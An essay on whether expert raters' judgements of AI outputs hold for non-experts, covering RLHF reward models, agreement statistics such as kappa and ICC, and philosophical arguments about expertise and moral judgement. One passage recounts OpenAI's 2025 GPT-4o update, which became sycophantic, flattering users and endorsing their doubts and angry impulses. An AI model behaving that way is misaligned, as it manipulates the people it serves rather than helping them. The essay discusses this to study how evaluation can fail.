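# Do expert judgements of AI behaviour hold for people who do not share the experts' experience?

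## What would it mean for a judgement of an AI system to carry over to other people?

Companies that develop AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge what the systems produce. A rater may score an output as correct, good or acceptable, or judge it better than another. Companies use these judgements to train a system and later to decide whether it is ready for the public. For specialised work, they increasingly hire experts, such as lawyers to judge contracts and psychiatrists to judge replies to people in distress.

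An expert's verdict on an AI system transfers if it also holds for raters, people or situations other than those it came from. Most people who use the finished system have never done the experts' work, and the experts may disagree with each other. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that three psychiatrists disagreed sharply over the same chatbot answers. A sceptic might say that a verdict never transfers far, because a judgement of professional work is valid only for those who share the work. Whether that is true depends largely on what "valid" means and on the kind of verdict.

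### How verdicts enter the making of an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, begins as a program that continues text. The *RLHF Book*, an online textbook, shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completed a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and several calendar entries.

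Developers turn a model like this into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it replies instead of rambling. Next they ask raters to judge competing answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Then the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

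Raters in RLHF mostly compare answers, since people can often tell which of two is better long before they could write the better one, as Nathan Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

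If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that each wins half the time. If answer A scores one point higher, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the verdicts as well as possible.

This formula has no term for the rater. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model learns to score A about one point higher, whether A's supporters come evenly from every group or all 73 are lawyers and the 27 who preferred B are all clients. If the lawyers' verdict doesn't hold for clients, nobody can detect that at this stage unless somebody recorded who chose which answer.

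RLHF is now one component of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a system for answers that a computer has checked. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no such check exists. A rubric is a written list of criteria that raters use to score an output, for example by adding points for sound structure and deducting them for invented facts. An AI model can then serve as an automated grader in place of a human rater, applying the rubric to outputs that the rubric's author never reads.

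Companies also use such verdicts to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked an update to GPT-4o before releasing it in April 2025. It ran automated tests, gave the new version to a small number of users, and had its own expert testers spend time with it. The test results looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, but began withdrawing it within days because the model had become flattering and endorsed people's doubts and angry impulses.

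The episode shows that two groups of raters can reach different verdicts on the same model, and that a company may have to act on one of them. It does not clearly show that experts judge better than the public. OpenAI did conclude that it should have paid more attention to its testers, but they had not named flattery as the problem, and some of them were more worried about tone and style. Their expertise was also in designing models, not in, say, the mental health of the people who would talk to one.

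### What a verdict is about, and whom it might reach

One task in *JudgmentBench* is to revise a contract's indemnification clause, which sets out who pays if something goes wrong, to favour the client more. A rater could ask at least three things about an AI system's draft.

Whether an AI system gets the law right is a question of fact. Anyone with the patience to look up the law can check it, and the answer does not depend on who checks.

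The quality of work is harder to judge, even for lawyers. Results are not a reliable measure of it because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a strong court brief can lose when the facts are bad, and a weak one can win when the law favours its side.

A verdict of conduct is a judgement of whether the system behaved acceptably. It concerns the people whom the behaviour affects, and many of them will not be lawyers. In this case, the system may have owed a user without a lawyer some warning about the risks of such a one-sided clause.

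OpenAI's list of what its reward signals should capture has the same mixture: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. Yet a rater who compares two drafts often answers only "which is better?", and the reward model then reduces everything that influenced the choice to one number. Lambert includes helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among these influences. Some of the resulting judgements could hold for everyone while others hold only in the workplace where the rater was trained, and the number doesn't show how much of each kind it reflects.

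The verdict on the clause might carry over to colleagues, meaning other lawyers who draft similar contracts. It might carry over to outsiders who have not done this kind of work, such as the client bound by the clause. Or it might carry over to other situations of use, such as a different legal system, a consumer lease, or a long conversation instead of a single test prompt. A system's deployment context consists of its actual users, their tasks and the circumstances in which they use it.

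Success in one of these directions is weak evidence about the others. Lawyers could all praise a clause that no client can follow. Clients could like a draft in a test and regret it when a dispute arises. Lambert's list of open questions includes whether labels made in a workplace transfer to end users. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) draw from the social sciences the general rule that a measurement method that is valid enough in one context may not be valid in another, so evaluators have to re-examine its validity each time they use it in a new context.

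### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what people use it to measure. The two are easy to confuse because agreement among experts feels like, and sometimes is, evidence that the experts are right.

Measurement specialists apply the term "validity" to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test that produced it. IMRF (2022), a teaching module from the Iowa Measurement Research Foundation, gives the example of a school spelling test. Even if the test is excellent, its scores no longer mean what they should if the teacher stops it after eight minutes when the instructions allow twelve. Similarly, a lawyer's ratings might be valid for choosing a drafting tool for law firms but not one for tenants.

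Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality. If every rater favours the longer answer, their agreement will be nearly perfect, and training with the resulting reward model will make the system long-winded. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, because the error is systematic. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, draws on measurement theory to distinguish systematic errors from random ones, which tend to cancel out over many ratings.

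*JudgmentBench* comes close to the opposite case, in which raters agree poorly but their verdicts are still useful. The researchers had an AI model produce legal work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, and asked practising lawyers to judge it. A single comparison matched the intended order only about 67% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the lawyers' errors were independent, two lawyers would agree on a given pair about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. But when the comparisons for each task were combined, the resulting order correlated with the intended one at 0.91 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Rubric scores from the same pool of lawyers reached only 0.15.

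So noisy verdicts can combine into a good measurement, and the form of the question can matter as much as the choice of rater. The exact figures call for some caution, because the intended order comes from prompts that the researchers wrote. They relied on one lawyer with over 30 years' experience to confirm that the differences were realistic, so the benchmark also depends on an expert's judgement.

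Averaging raters' judgements also assumes that the raters have settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none and produce an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. There is little point in asking whether a verdict carries over to other people if it changes when the same person is asked again.

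Reliability also has a scope. Agreement among psychiatrists indicates what would happen if another psychiatrist made the judgement, but not if a patient did. IMRF also warns that agreement between scorers is no substitute for consistency in the performance they score. Two raters may agree perfectly about an AI system's answers to five prompts, yet its answer to a sixth may be nothing like the others.

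### How researchers put a number on agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

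Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers from a chatbot, and agree on 82. Two raters who each accepted 90% of answers at random would, on average, both accept 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would also agree on 82. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.

Of the 100 answers, both raters accept 81, both reject 1, and each rejects 9 that the other accepts. The second rater rejects 1 of the 10 answers that the first rejects and 9 of the 90 that the first accepts. Both rates are one in ten, so knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. If each rater had accepted 50 answers and they had still agreed on 82, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.64.

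Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who examined dogs' eyes and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The same problem occurs in evaluations of AI. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations but had low kappas because the great majority of items were classed as "correct".

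Such a kappa can reflect disagreement that matters, not just a quirk of the formula. If the rejected answers are the dangerous ones, agreement about rejections is what matters. In the worked example, both raters rejected only 1 of the 19 answers that either of them rejected. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. For the left eyes, agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no".

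Krippendorff's alpha has the same zero and maximum as kappa, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can take account of the size of a disagreement. On a five-point scale, for example, ratings of 1 and 5 can count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. One drawback, mentioned in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025), is that alpha does not separate a consistent bias from random scatter, so a strict rater can lower it as much as a careless one.

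The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. At an ICC of 0.8, those differences account for 80% of the variance, and the raters and other sources of error account for the rest. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, the gap lowers an ICC for absolute agreement but not one for consistency, so Geijer and colleagues want researchers to always report which version they used. The ICC also rises when the items differ more from one another, so the same raters, taking the same care, will get a higher value on a mixture of terrible and excellent answers than on uniformly decent ones.

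### Three meanings of "valid only for those who share the work"

These statistics all describe whether people agree, but the sceptic's sentence is about what a verdict is worth to people outside the work. That sentence can mean three different things.

The *access* claim is that only insiders, people who have done the kind of work in question, can tell what is good. On this view, whether the clause is well drafted is a matter of fact, but outsiders lack the experience to detect it. The lawyer's verdict is then true for everybody, including clients, who have to take it on trust. The claim can be partly tested by checking whether insiders are better than outsiders at spotting flaws that later cause trouble.

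The *standing* claim is that only insiders have the right to decide, even when an outsider's judgement is correct. For example, the nurses on a ward might claim the final say over how an AI system writes their handover notes, without claiming to judge the notes better than a consultant who has studied a hundred wards. Accuracy scores cannot settle this dispute because it is about authority, which usually depends on who bears the consequences and who is responsible for the work.

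The *relativity* claim is that whether the verdict is true depends on the group. "This is a good brief" would mean "this is a good brief by the standards of our practice". If another group calls the brief bad, neither group is mistaken, and no further fact could settle the disagreement. An outsider can still learn the group's standards and correctly report that the brief meets them, but nothing follows about whether the outsider should think the brief is good.

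People often have either access or standing but not both. A patient usually cannot assess a surgeon's technique but still has the right to refuse the operation. A veteran of tobacco advertising may know better than anyone which campaign will work on teenagers, but that knowledge gives them no right to run it. Discussions of AI evaluation tend to mix the two. On who should label text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues say that sociolinguists are practised at identifying linguistic patterns and that members of the groups bring insight from experience. Both reasons concern access. They also want people with a stake in the matter to help decide what "demeaning" should mean, which seems closer to standing, although they present it mainly as a way to broaden the expertise involved.

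The claims also have different implications for a developer. If only access matters, the developer should hire insiders and apply their verdicts to everyone. If standing matters, the nurses' verdicts should govern the system on their own ward, and the developer would need to ask the people on any other ward. If relativity is true, a reward model that pools verdicts from several professions averages answers to different questions, and its scores may match no group's standards.

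Relativity, the view that truth varies between people, is easily confused with the much weaker claim that validity depends on use. Lawyers' ratings can be valid for choosing a law firm's software and invalid for choosing a tenant's, even if truth is the same for lawyers and tenants. The ratings may be true but answer a different question from the tenant's.

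## Must a judge have done the work in question?

The access claim is that only people who have done a kind of work can tell whether it is good. This claim is far older than AI. Philosophers have argued about it in discussing poems, pleasures, chess and houses, and sociologists have tested part of it by experiment.

Suppose an AI system drafts a brief, the written argument a lawyer submits to a court, for a builder whose customer is suing him for finishing an extension late. Four people read the draft. One is a litigator who writes similar briefs every week. Another is a retired lawyer who wrote them for thirty years and stopped ten years ago. The third is the judge who will decide the case, who reads hundreds of briefs a year but has never written one, as can happen in countries where people become judges straight after their legal training. The fourth is the builder, who has never seen a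 brief. If a rater must have done the work, the judge's opinion counts for no more than the builder's.

### Hume: practice in judging

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to explain how one opinion of a poem can be better than another if beauty is a feeling in the reader. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beauty belongs to the feeling, but certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce that feeling.
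2. These qualities often occur in small amounts or mixed with others, so many people miss them, just as a person with a fever cannot judge flavours.
3. Good sense, delicacy of perception, practice, comparison with other works and freedom from prejudice all make a person better at noticing them.
4. Few people have all five advantages. The "joint verdict" of those who do is the standard of taste.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one complains of a slight taste of leather and the other of a taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Their verdicts differed, but both were right, because each had noticed a different part of the same flaw. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the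 cask, but much harder to prove.

Nothing in the story suggests that either man had ever made wine. Hume asks a critic to practise by frequently studying a particular kind of beauty, and he thinks people become skilled at judging, as at making, by doing a lot of it. On this view the judge in the builder's case is a well-practised critic of briefs, perhaps better practised than a litigator who mostly reads her own.

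Hume also says a critic must judge a speech from its intended audience's position and by its purpose, which is to persuade. A brief is much like a speech, so the litigator has to imagine herself as the judge. The client, a builder, is poorly placed to assess the draft because he badly wants to win and has nothing to compare it with. Hume thought even a crude painting has enough colour and likeness to impress someone who has never seen a better one, and an AI system's fluent prose could easily have that effect on the builder.

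One objection is that the argument is circular, because it defines good works as those that good critics like and then identifies good critics by their liking for good works. Hume replies that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate and argue about. That seems right for practice and delicacy, since one can count the briefs a person has read, or hide a flaw in a brief and see who finds it. Prejudice is harder to check, particularly if all the available critics share it.

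Even ideal critics would not always agree. Hume accepts that some readers prefer a concise style and others a rich one, and that no standard can decide between them. If the litigator likes the brief's clipped sentences and the judge doesn't, neither is mistaken. A reward model would still have to give the sentences a single score.

### Mill: knowledge of both sides

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill ranked pleasures by quality as well as amount. He held that the only evidence of a pleasure's worth is the preference of people who have felt it, so anyone comparing two pleasures must have experienced both. If all or almost all such people decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, the majority's judgement is final, because nobody else has relevant evidence. In Mill's example, a fool who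 disagrees with Socrates about the good life knows only one side of the question.

This is close to how companies collect comparisons for a reward model. People who have seen two options choose between them, and their verdict is final because nothing else is available to check it. But having "seen" both can mean very little. A rater who spends ten minutes on two drafts of the builder's brief has read both but hasn't gone through a lawsuit with either, so she lacks the experience that would tell her which one the builder should want.

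Mill also claims only that his judges can say which pleasure is better "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". That excludes most of what matters about a brief, because people write briefs almost entirely for their consequences. There is other evidence about a brief too, such as whether the cases it cites exist and support its point. Mill's argument is strongest for something like how tiresome the draft is to read, which the judge can assess without the litigator's help.

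The retired lawyer raises a further problem. Mill called the capacity for higher feelings a "tender plant" that dies without exercise, so having once known both sides is not enough. This is plausible for skills as well as feelings. But Mill also uses it to explain away people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones, by saying they must already have lost the ability to enjoy the higher kind. If he can always say that a dissenter has lost the capacity to judge, no dissent can count against him. A company that dropped every rater who disagreed with the majority would have the same problem, because its raters would agree only as a result of the exclusions.

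### MacIntyre: goods that only participants can have

Neither Hume nor Mill says that a critic must have made the kind of thing he judges. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), comes much closer to saying so. He imagines an adult who pays a child in sweets to play chess. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he or she has every reason to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess demands, and cheating would then deprive the child of what he or she is playing for.

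Sweets, money and status are external goods of chess, because a person can get them in other ways. The enjoyment of a fine attack is an internal good, because a person can get it only by playing chess or a similar game. MacIntyre calls activities with internal goods practices. He argues that people can recognise these goods only by taking part in the practice, so people without that experience are not competent to judge them.

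Some of the merits of a legal brief are like this. Suppose the AI system concedes in the opening paragraph that the extension was late, so that the court will trust what it says about the customer's repeated changes to the plans. The litigator may admire the concession even though it looks to the client like giving in.

The argument depends on a doubtful step from having a good to recognising it. Only a player can have the satisfaction of finding a brilliant combination, but it doesn't follow that only a player can see that the combination is brilliant. The judge has never had the satisfaction of writing a well-timed concession, yet she has seen hundreds and knows which ones worked on her. MacIntyre relaxes the requirement when he discusses portrait painting, where he accepts as a competent judge either a painter or someone willing to learn systematically what the painter has to teach. This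 version, which requires a long education by practitioners instead of participation, is much easier to believe.

MacIntyre's argument is also narrow, since it gives insiders no special authority over external goods, such as the money the brief saves the builder or the verdict it wins him.

### Aristotle: the person who lives in the house

In *Politics*, Aristotle gives the classic reply to the access claim while discussing whether ordinary citizens should hold power over the expert few. He concedes that each citizen knows less than a specialist, but argues that citizens who are not too brutish may together judge as well or better. He adds that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the man who made it, and a host judges a dinner better than the cook.

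All three have experience of using the thing rather than making it, and the steersman is highly skilled. In the court case, the judge is like the steersman because she has to use the brief to reach a decision, and the client is like the householder, who has to live with the result. Aristotle's point counts against any rule that only people who write briefs should rate them.

He limits it to arts whose products other people can understand, which is a serious restriction. A householder notices dark rooms and a leaking roof, but may not learn that the foundations are too shallow until the walls crack. Similarly, the client knows better than anyone whether the draft has its facts right, such as who ordered the windows and which weeks it rained. But if the AI system overlooked a clause in the contract that would have ended the case, the client could not tell from the draft. He could lose without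 ever finding out that he had a better argument.

### Collins and Evans: talking about work without doing it

In the 1990s the sociologist Harry Collins spent so much time with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, that he began to argue with them about physics, though he could not do their calculations or build their instruments. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build two four-kilometre detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced background noise to the required level, so the rest was a matter of scaling up. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the big detectors would. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought this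 would be an engineering nuisance rather than a fundamental problem.

Collins built on the objections of a physicist who had fallen out with the project, so he did not find the weak point alone, but he did know what to question. He and his colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, including the judgements its members express in it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. They claim that a person with only interactional expertise can understand a field well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's.

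The claim that people can understand a practice without taking part in it goes against a long philosophical tradition that ties understanding to bodily practice. It grew partly out of a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. His opponent Douglas Lenat offered Madeleine as a counterexample, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent. Collins concluded that a community needs practice in order to have a language worth learning, but that an individual can learn it by talking. A person who had never held a racket could in principle come to understand tennis by talking with players for years.

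Institutions already rely on something like this. Collins (2016) observes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that scientists who review papers have rarely done the exact work they are reviewing, and that managers of large technical projects choose between technologies they do not build themselves. The judge in the builder's case is a good candidate for this kind of expertise in litigation.

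### The imitation-game tests

Collins and Evans test the idea with a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A member of a group puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. The pretender passes if the questioner can't tell them apart. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes early games. In one, questioners could not tell colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people talking about colour, from people with normal colour vision, as Collins told Scientific American in *Scientists Know Better Than You*. In later tests, Collins reports, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people, who seldom hear blind people talk about their lives, passed as blind 13% of the time.

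Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and the other two picked him as the real physicist. The test was easier than it sounds, because the rules banned mathematical and personal questions and the organisers edited out signs of style. It still showed that a person who had never worked in the field could discuss its substance convincingly.

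Imitation is only indirectly relevant to rating, since a rater has to recognise good work, not produce it. A later test in Collins (2016), *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, is more directly relevant. Nine people answered eight new questions. They were three physicists in the field, Collins, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups then marked the anonymised answers out of 32.

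| Who marked | Physicists' answers | Collins's answers | Astronomers' answers | Social scientists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Two physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

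The physicists in the field marked their colleagues ten points higher than the social scientists, and Collins, who had never done the work, marked them twelve points higher. He therefore separated strong answers from weak ones at least as sharply as the people who had done it. Social scientists with no exposure to the field gave everyone nearly the same mark. The two physicists from other specialties did only a little better, and one of them marked almost at random, so a degree in a neighbouring subject did not replace years of conversation with people in the field. The study was very small, and Collins designed it himself, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can learn to judge the work only by doing it.

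The test also shows how such knowledge becomes outdated. Collins had by then been attending only about one meeting a year. He marked the physicists down on a question about why a future detector should go underground, because he thought they had missed the main reason, which had to do with wind. His explanation had been standard ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds. The retired lawyer could make the same mistake by relying on a precedent that a higher court has overturned. Collins thought a short conversation would have filled most of his technical gaps, but relearning whose opinions to trust would take years. Similarly, a retired lawyer can look up new cases more easily than he can learn what the present judges find persuasive.

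One experiment gives less support to the idea that conversation can replace experience. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once while pretending to be in the other group. Another 221 people judged whether the descriptions were genuine. When deciding whether a speaker was really blind, a judge with no leaning towards either answer would have been right about 68% of the time if blind, 63% if a specialist who taught blind people to get about, and 59% if sighted with little contact with blind people. (These percentages are converted from the reported sensitivity scores.) The specialists had 13 years' experience on average, but their lead over other sighted judges was not statistically significant.

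In this study, unlike the earlier one, blind speakers also failed to fool sighted judges. Perhaps blind people learn a good deal about sight from listening to sighted people, but not what sighted people notice at a junction. Insiders therefore seem to have a real but modest advantage at recognising their own experience. Length may have inflated or obscured that advantage, since the genuine descriptions of blindness were nearly twice as long as the imitations.

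### Standpoint theory: harms that practitioners miss

Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s, starting from the premise that what people notice depends on their social position. People harmed by a practice cannot overlook that harm, as those who run the practice often can. They usually also have to learn how the people in charge think, in order to deal with them. They are therefore well placed to see harms that the practitioners miss. Most defenders of the theory add that people do not gain this insight automatically from their position but have to work it out, often together.

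The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in north-west England after the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive caesium over their hills. Government scientists penned some sheep on small plots for an experiment. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. The farmers bore the losses, but they also knew sheep, and Collins and Evans attribute the farmers' right to be heard to that practical skill. The case is therefore consistent with standpoint theory but does not prove it.

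The theory favours the client in the builder's case. Suppose the brief wins by describing his business as too small and disorganised to keep proper records. The litigator considers this a sound tactic, but the client realises that the brief is public and his next customer may read it. His objection is partly about access, since he noticed something the lawyers had not, and partly about standing, since it is his reputation.

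However, being affected by a practice does not guarantee understanding it. The client may see a harm that everyone else missed and still be wrong about why the lawyers accepted it. Collins reports imitation games in South Africa in which white participants understood black participants much better than black participants understood them, the opposite of what others had argued was true in the United States. He suspects that changing power relations are involved. If so, researchers have to find out who understands whom in each place.

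### Why agreement among insiders may be weak evidence

Hume's standard is the joint verdict of qualified people, and Mill's is the verdict of a majority of them. Both seem more trustworthy as more of these people agree, but this depends on why they agree.

Suppose five litigators judge whether a brief's main argument is sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will agree on about 33% of briefs, and they will be right on 99.9% of those. Now suppose they all learnt the same mistaken rule in training, and it makes all five wrong on 10% of briefs. On the remaining briefs their errors are independent and each litigator is right 89% of the time, which keeps each one's overall accuracy at 80%. The five now agree on 60% of briefs, but they are right on only 83% of those, hardly more than the 80% that one litigator achieves alone.

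Shared training can make a panel look more reliable while making its agreement weaker evidence that it is right. Aristotle's hope that many ordinary people will judge well together also depends on their making different mistakes, so if fluent prose impresses every client, asking a thousand of them is little better than asking one.

The scientists in the Chernobyl case made an error of this kind. They first told the farmers that the caesium would soon stop entering the grass. They had relied on knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium, but the hills were largely acid peat, which leaves it available to plants. Another scientist with the same assumptions would have confirmed the forecast.

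Experts can also agree because they rely on one another. The physicist Joseph Weber had lost his field's confidence through earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper claiming new evidence for them. Collins read it, asked around, and found that nobody else had. The physicists were probably right to ignore it, and an outsider would not have known to, since the paper looked respectable. But they agreed because many of them had adopted one judgement about Weber's reputation, without reading the paper themselves.

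Fluency in a field also does not protect anyone from its errors. Collins deliberately defines expertise without reference to truth, so a person can be an expert in astrology as well as astronomy. A sociologist who passed as an astrologer would have shown that he understood astrologers, and he would presumably agree with them about which horoscopes were well made, but none of this would be evidence that any horoscope was true.

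Agreement among insiders can still be informative, because training spreads knowledge as well as mistakes. To tell which of the two produced the agreement, we need a check from outside the group, like the key in Hume's cask. For a brief, that might be a planted citation to an overturned case. Hume also thought that foreigners and later generations expose the faults of writers whom local fashion has protected. Among the four readers, the judge and the retired lawyer partly fill that role. If they dislike something that every practising litigator admires, their dissent may be more informative than a sixth litigator's approval.

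### Which premises survive

The premise that a judge must have done the work is too strict. Collins's marks count against it, and MacIntyre himself gives up most of it in his remark about painting. But many flaws are invisible to people who haven't had long exposure to work of the same kind and correction from those who understand it. In the builder's case, the judge has had that exposure and the client has not.

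Mill's requirement that judges know both sides applies when they judge what something is like to experience, but not when they judge whether it is sound. A majority verdict is never final where there is another way to check. Mill is right that judgement decays with disuse. The retired lawyer can probably still tell a well-built argument from a padded one, but someone else should check whether the law has changed.

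Aristotle and the standpoint theorists are right that people who use something, or are harmed by it, learn things that practitioners do not know. The client is the best of the four at catching a false statement about his building site, and the most likely to notice what he would lose by winning. He is still not qualified by this to say whether the legal argument is sound. A company that let only practising litigators rate its briefs would miss what he knows, along with the opinion of the judge, whom every brief is meant to persuade.

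## Are moral verdicts different from verdicts of quality?

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her and asks it to keep this secret. The chatbot can alert a safety team at the company that runs it, and the team can call the local child-protection service. The chatbot gives the girl a helpline number and urges her to call it, but alerts nobody.

Three raters read the conversation. A defence lawyer approves of the chatbot telling no one, because people stop confiding in an adviser who passes on what they say. A child-protection worker thinks the chatbot should have raised the alarm, because the girl could be badly hurt before she finds the courage to ring. A parent of two teenagers, who has done neither job, thinks it should have told the girl's mother.

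A company could test readers of the builder's brief by planting a citation to an overturned case and seeing who caught it. But it would have to decide what counts as a moral error before it could plant one in this conversation. That might only mean that moral experts are hard to identify, or it might mean that there is no single right answer and each rater is right by the standards of their own work, as the relativity claim implies.

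### Singer's case for moral experts

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that their subject offered any moral guidance. Singer (2015) recalls two of them in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

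Peter Singer had challenged this view in a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts". He argues, without relying on any special moral sense, that someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat has to gather facts, decide which of them matter, combine them with a basic moral position, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. In the reprint in his *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he concludes that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, can be expected to reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage.

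A person like that could narrow the raters' dispute. The lawyer assumes that teenagers will stop talking to a chatbot that reports abuse. The parent assumes that the mother doesn't already know, and that she could protect her daughter if she knew. These are questions of fact, and the child-protection worker probably knows most about them. An ethicist might add that the chatbot never promised secrecy, so the lawyer needs another reason to think it owed the girl silence.

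But Singer's procedure starts from a basic moral position, and his best-known argument shows how much philosophical skill can do to change one. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn someone who fails to save a distant child at a similar cost. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict. He accepts that a person could remove the conflict by deciding that it is fine to let the nearby child drown, although few would want to. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) similarly limits the philosopher's job to setting out the theoretical advantages and disadvantages of each position so that people can choose better, without expecting them all to agree.

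Suppose the lawyer says that confidentiality outweighs a serious risk to a child. The ethicist can ask whether she would say the same about a teacher who kept such a secret. If she sincerely says yes, her position is consistent, and the ethicist may not be able to change her mind through skill in argument alone.

### McGrath: no independent check

Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather without knowing any meteorology. The philosopher Sarah McGrath (2023) argues that we typically have no comparable way to identify a moral expert. To decide that someone judges moral questions unusually well, we have to make moral judgements of our own, so we tend to credit superior judgement to people who agree with us. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. If so, two companies with different theories could each recruit a panel of experts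 that the other would reject.

The company in the girl's case has this problem. If its managers already think that safety matters more than secrecy, they will see the child-protection worker as the moral expert. They could test part of her competence by asking her to predict what happens after reports of abuse, then comparing her predictions with the records. The records might show how often the violence stopped, but not how much a broken confidence should count against a prevented injury.

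McGrath thinks that deferring to another person about morality can produce moral knowledge, and she does not conclude that people should never do it. She objects that people who adopt a verdict only because an expert gave it usually can't explain why it is right, and can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

Other philosophers explain the unease about moral deference differently. Sliwa traces it to badly chosen examples, and Williamson to a parochial preference for autonomy. McGrath (2026) defends her own account against both in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that the unease is people's ordinary suspicion of deferring to an equal.

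All these accounts allow an expert's moral verdict to be true for everyone, so none of them supports relativity. But McGrath's objection gives a company a reason to collect raters' arguments along with their verdicts, because if the company reveals what the girl said in confidence, it owes her a better explanation than that an expert recommended doing so.

### Do philosophers give steadier verdicts?

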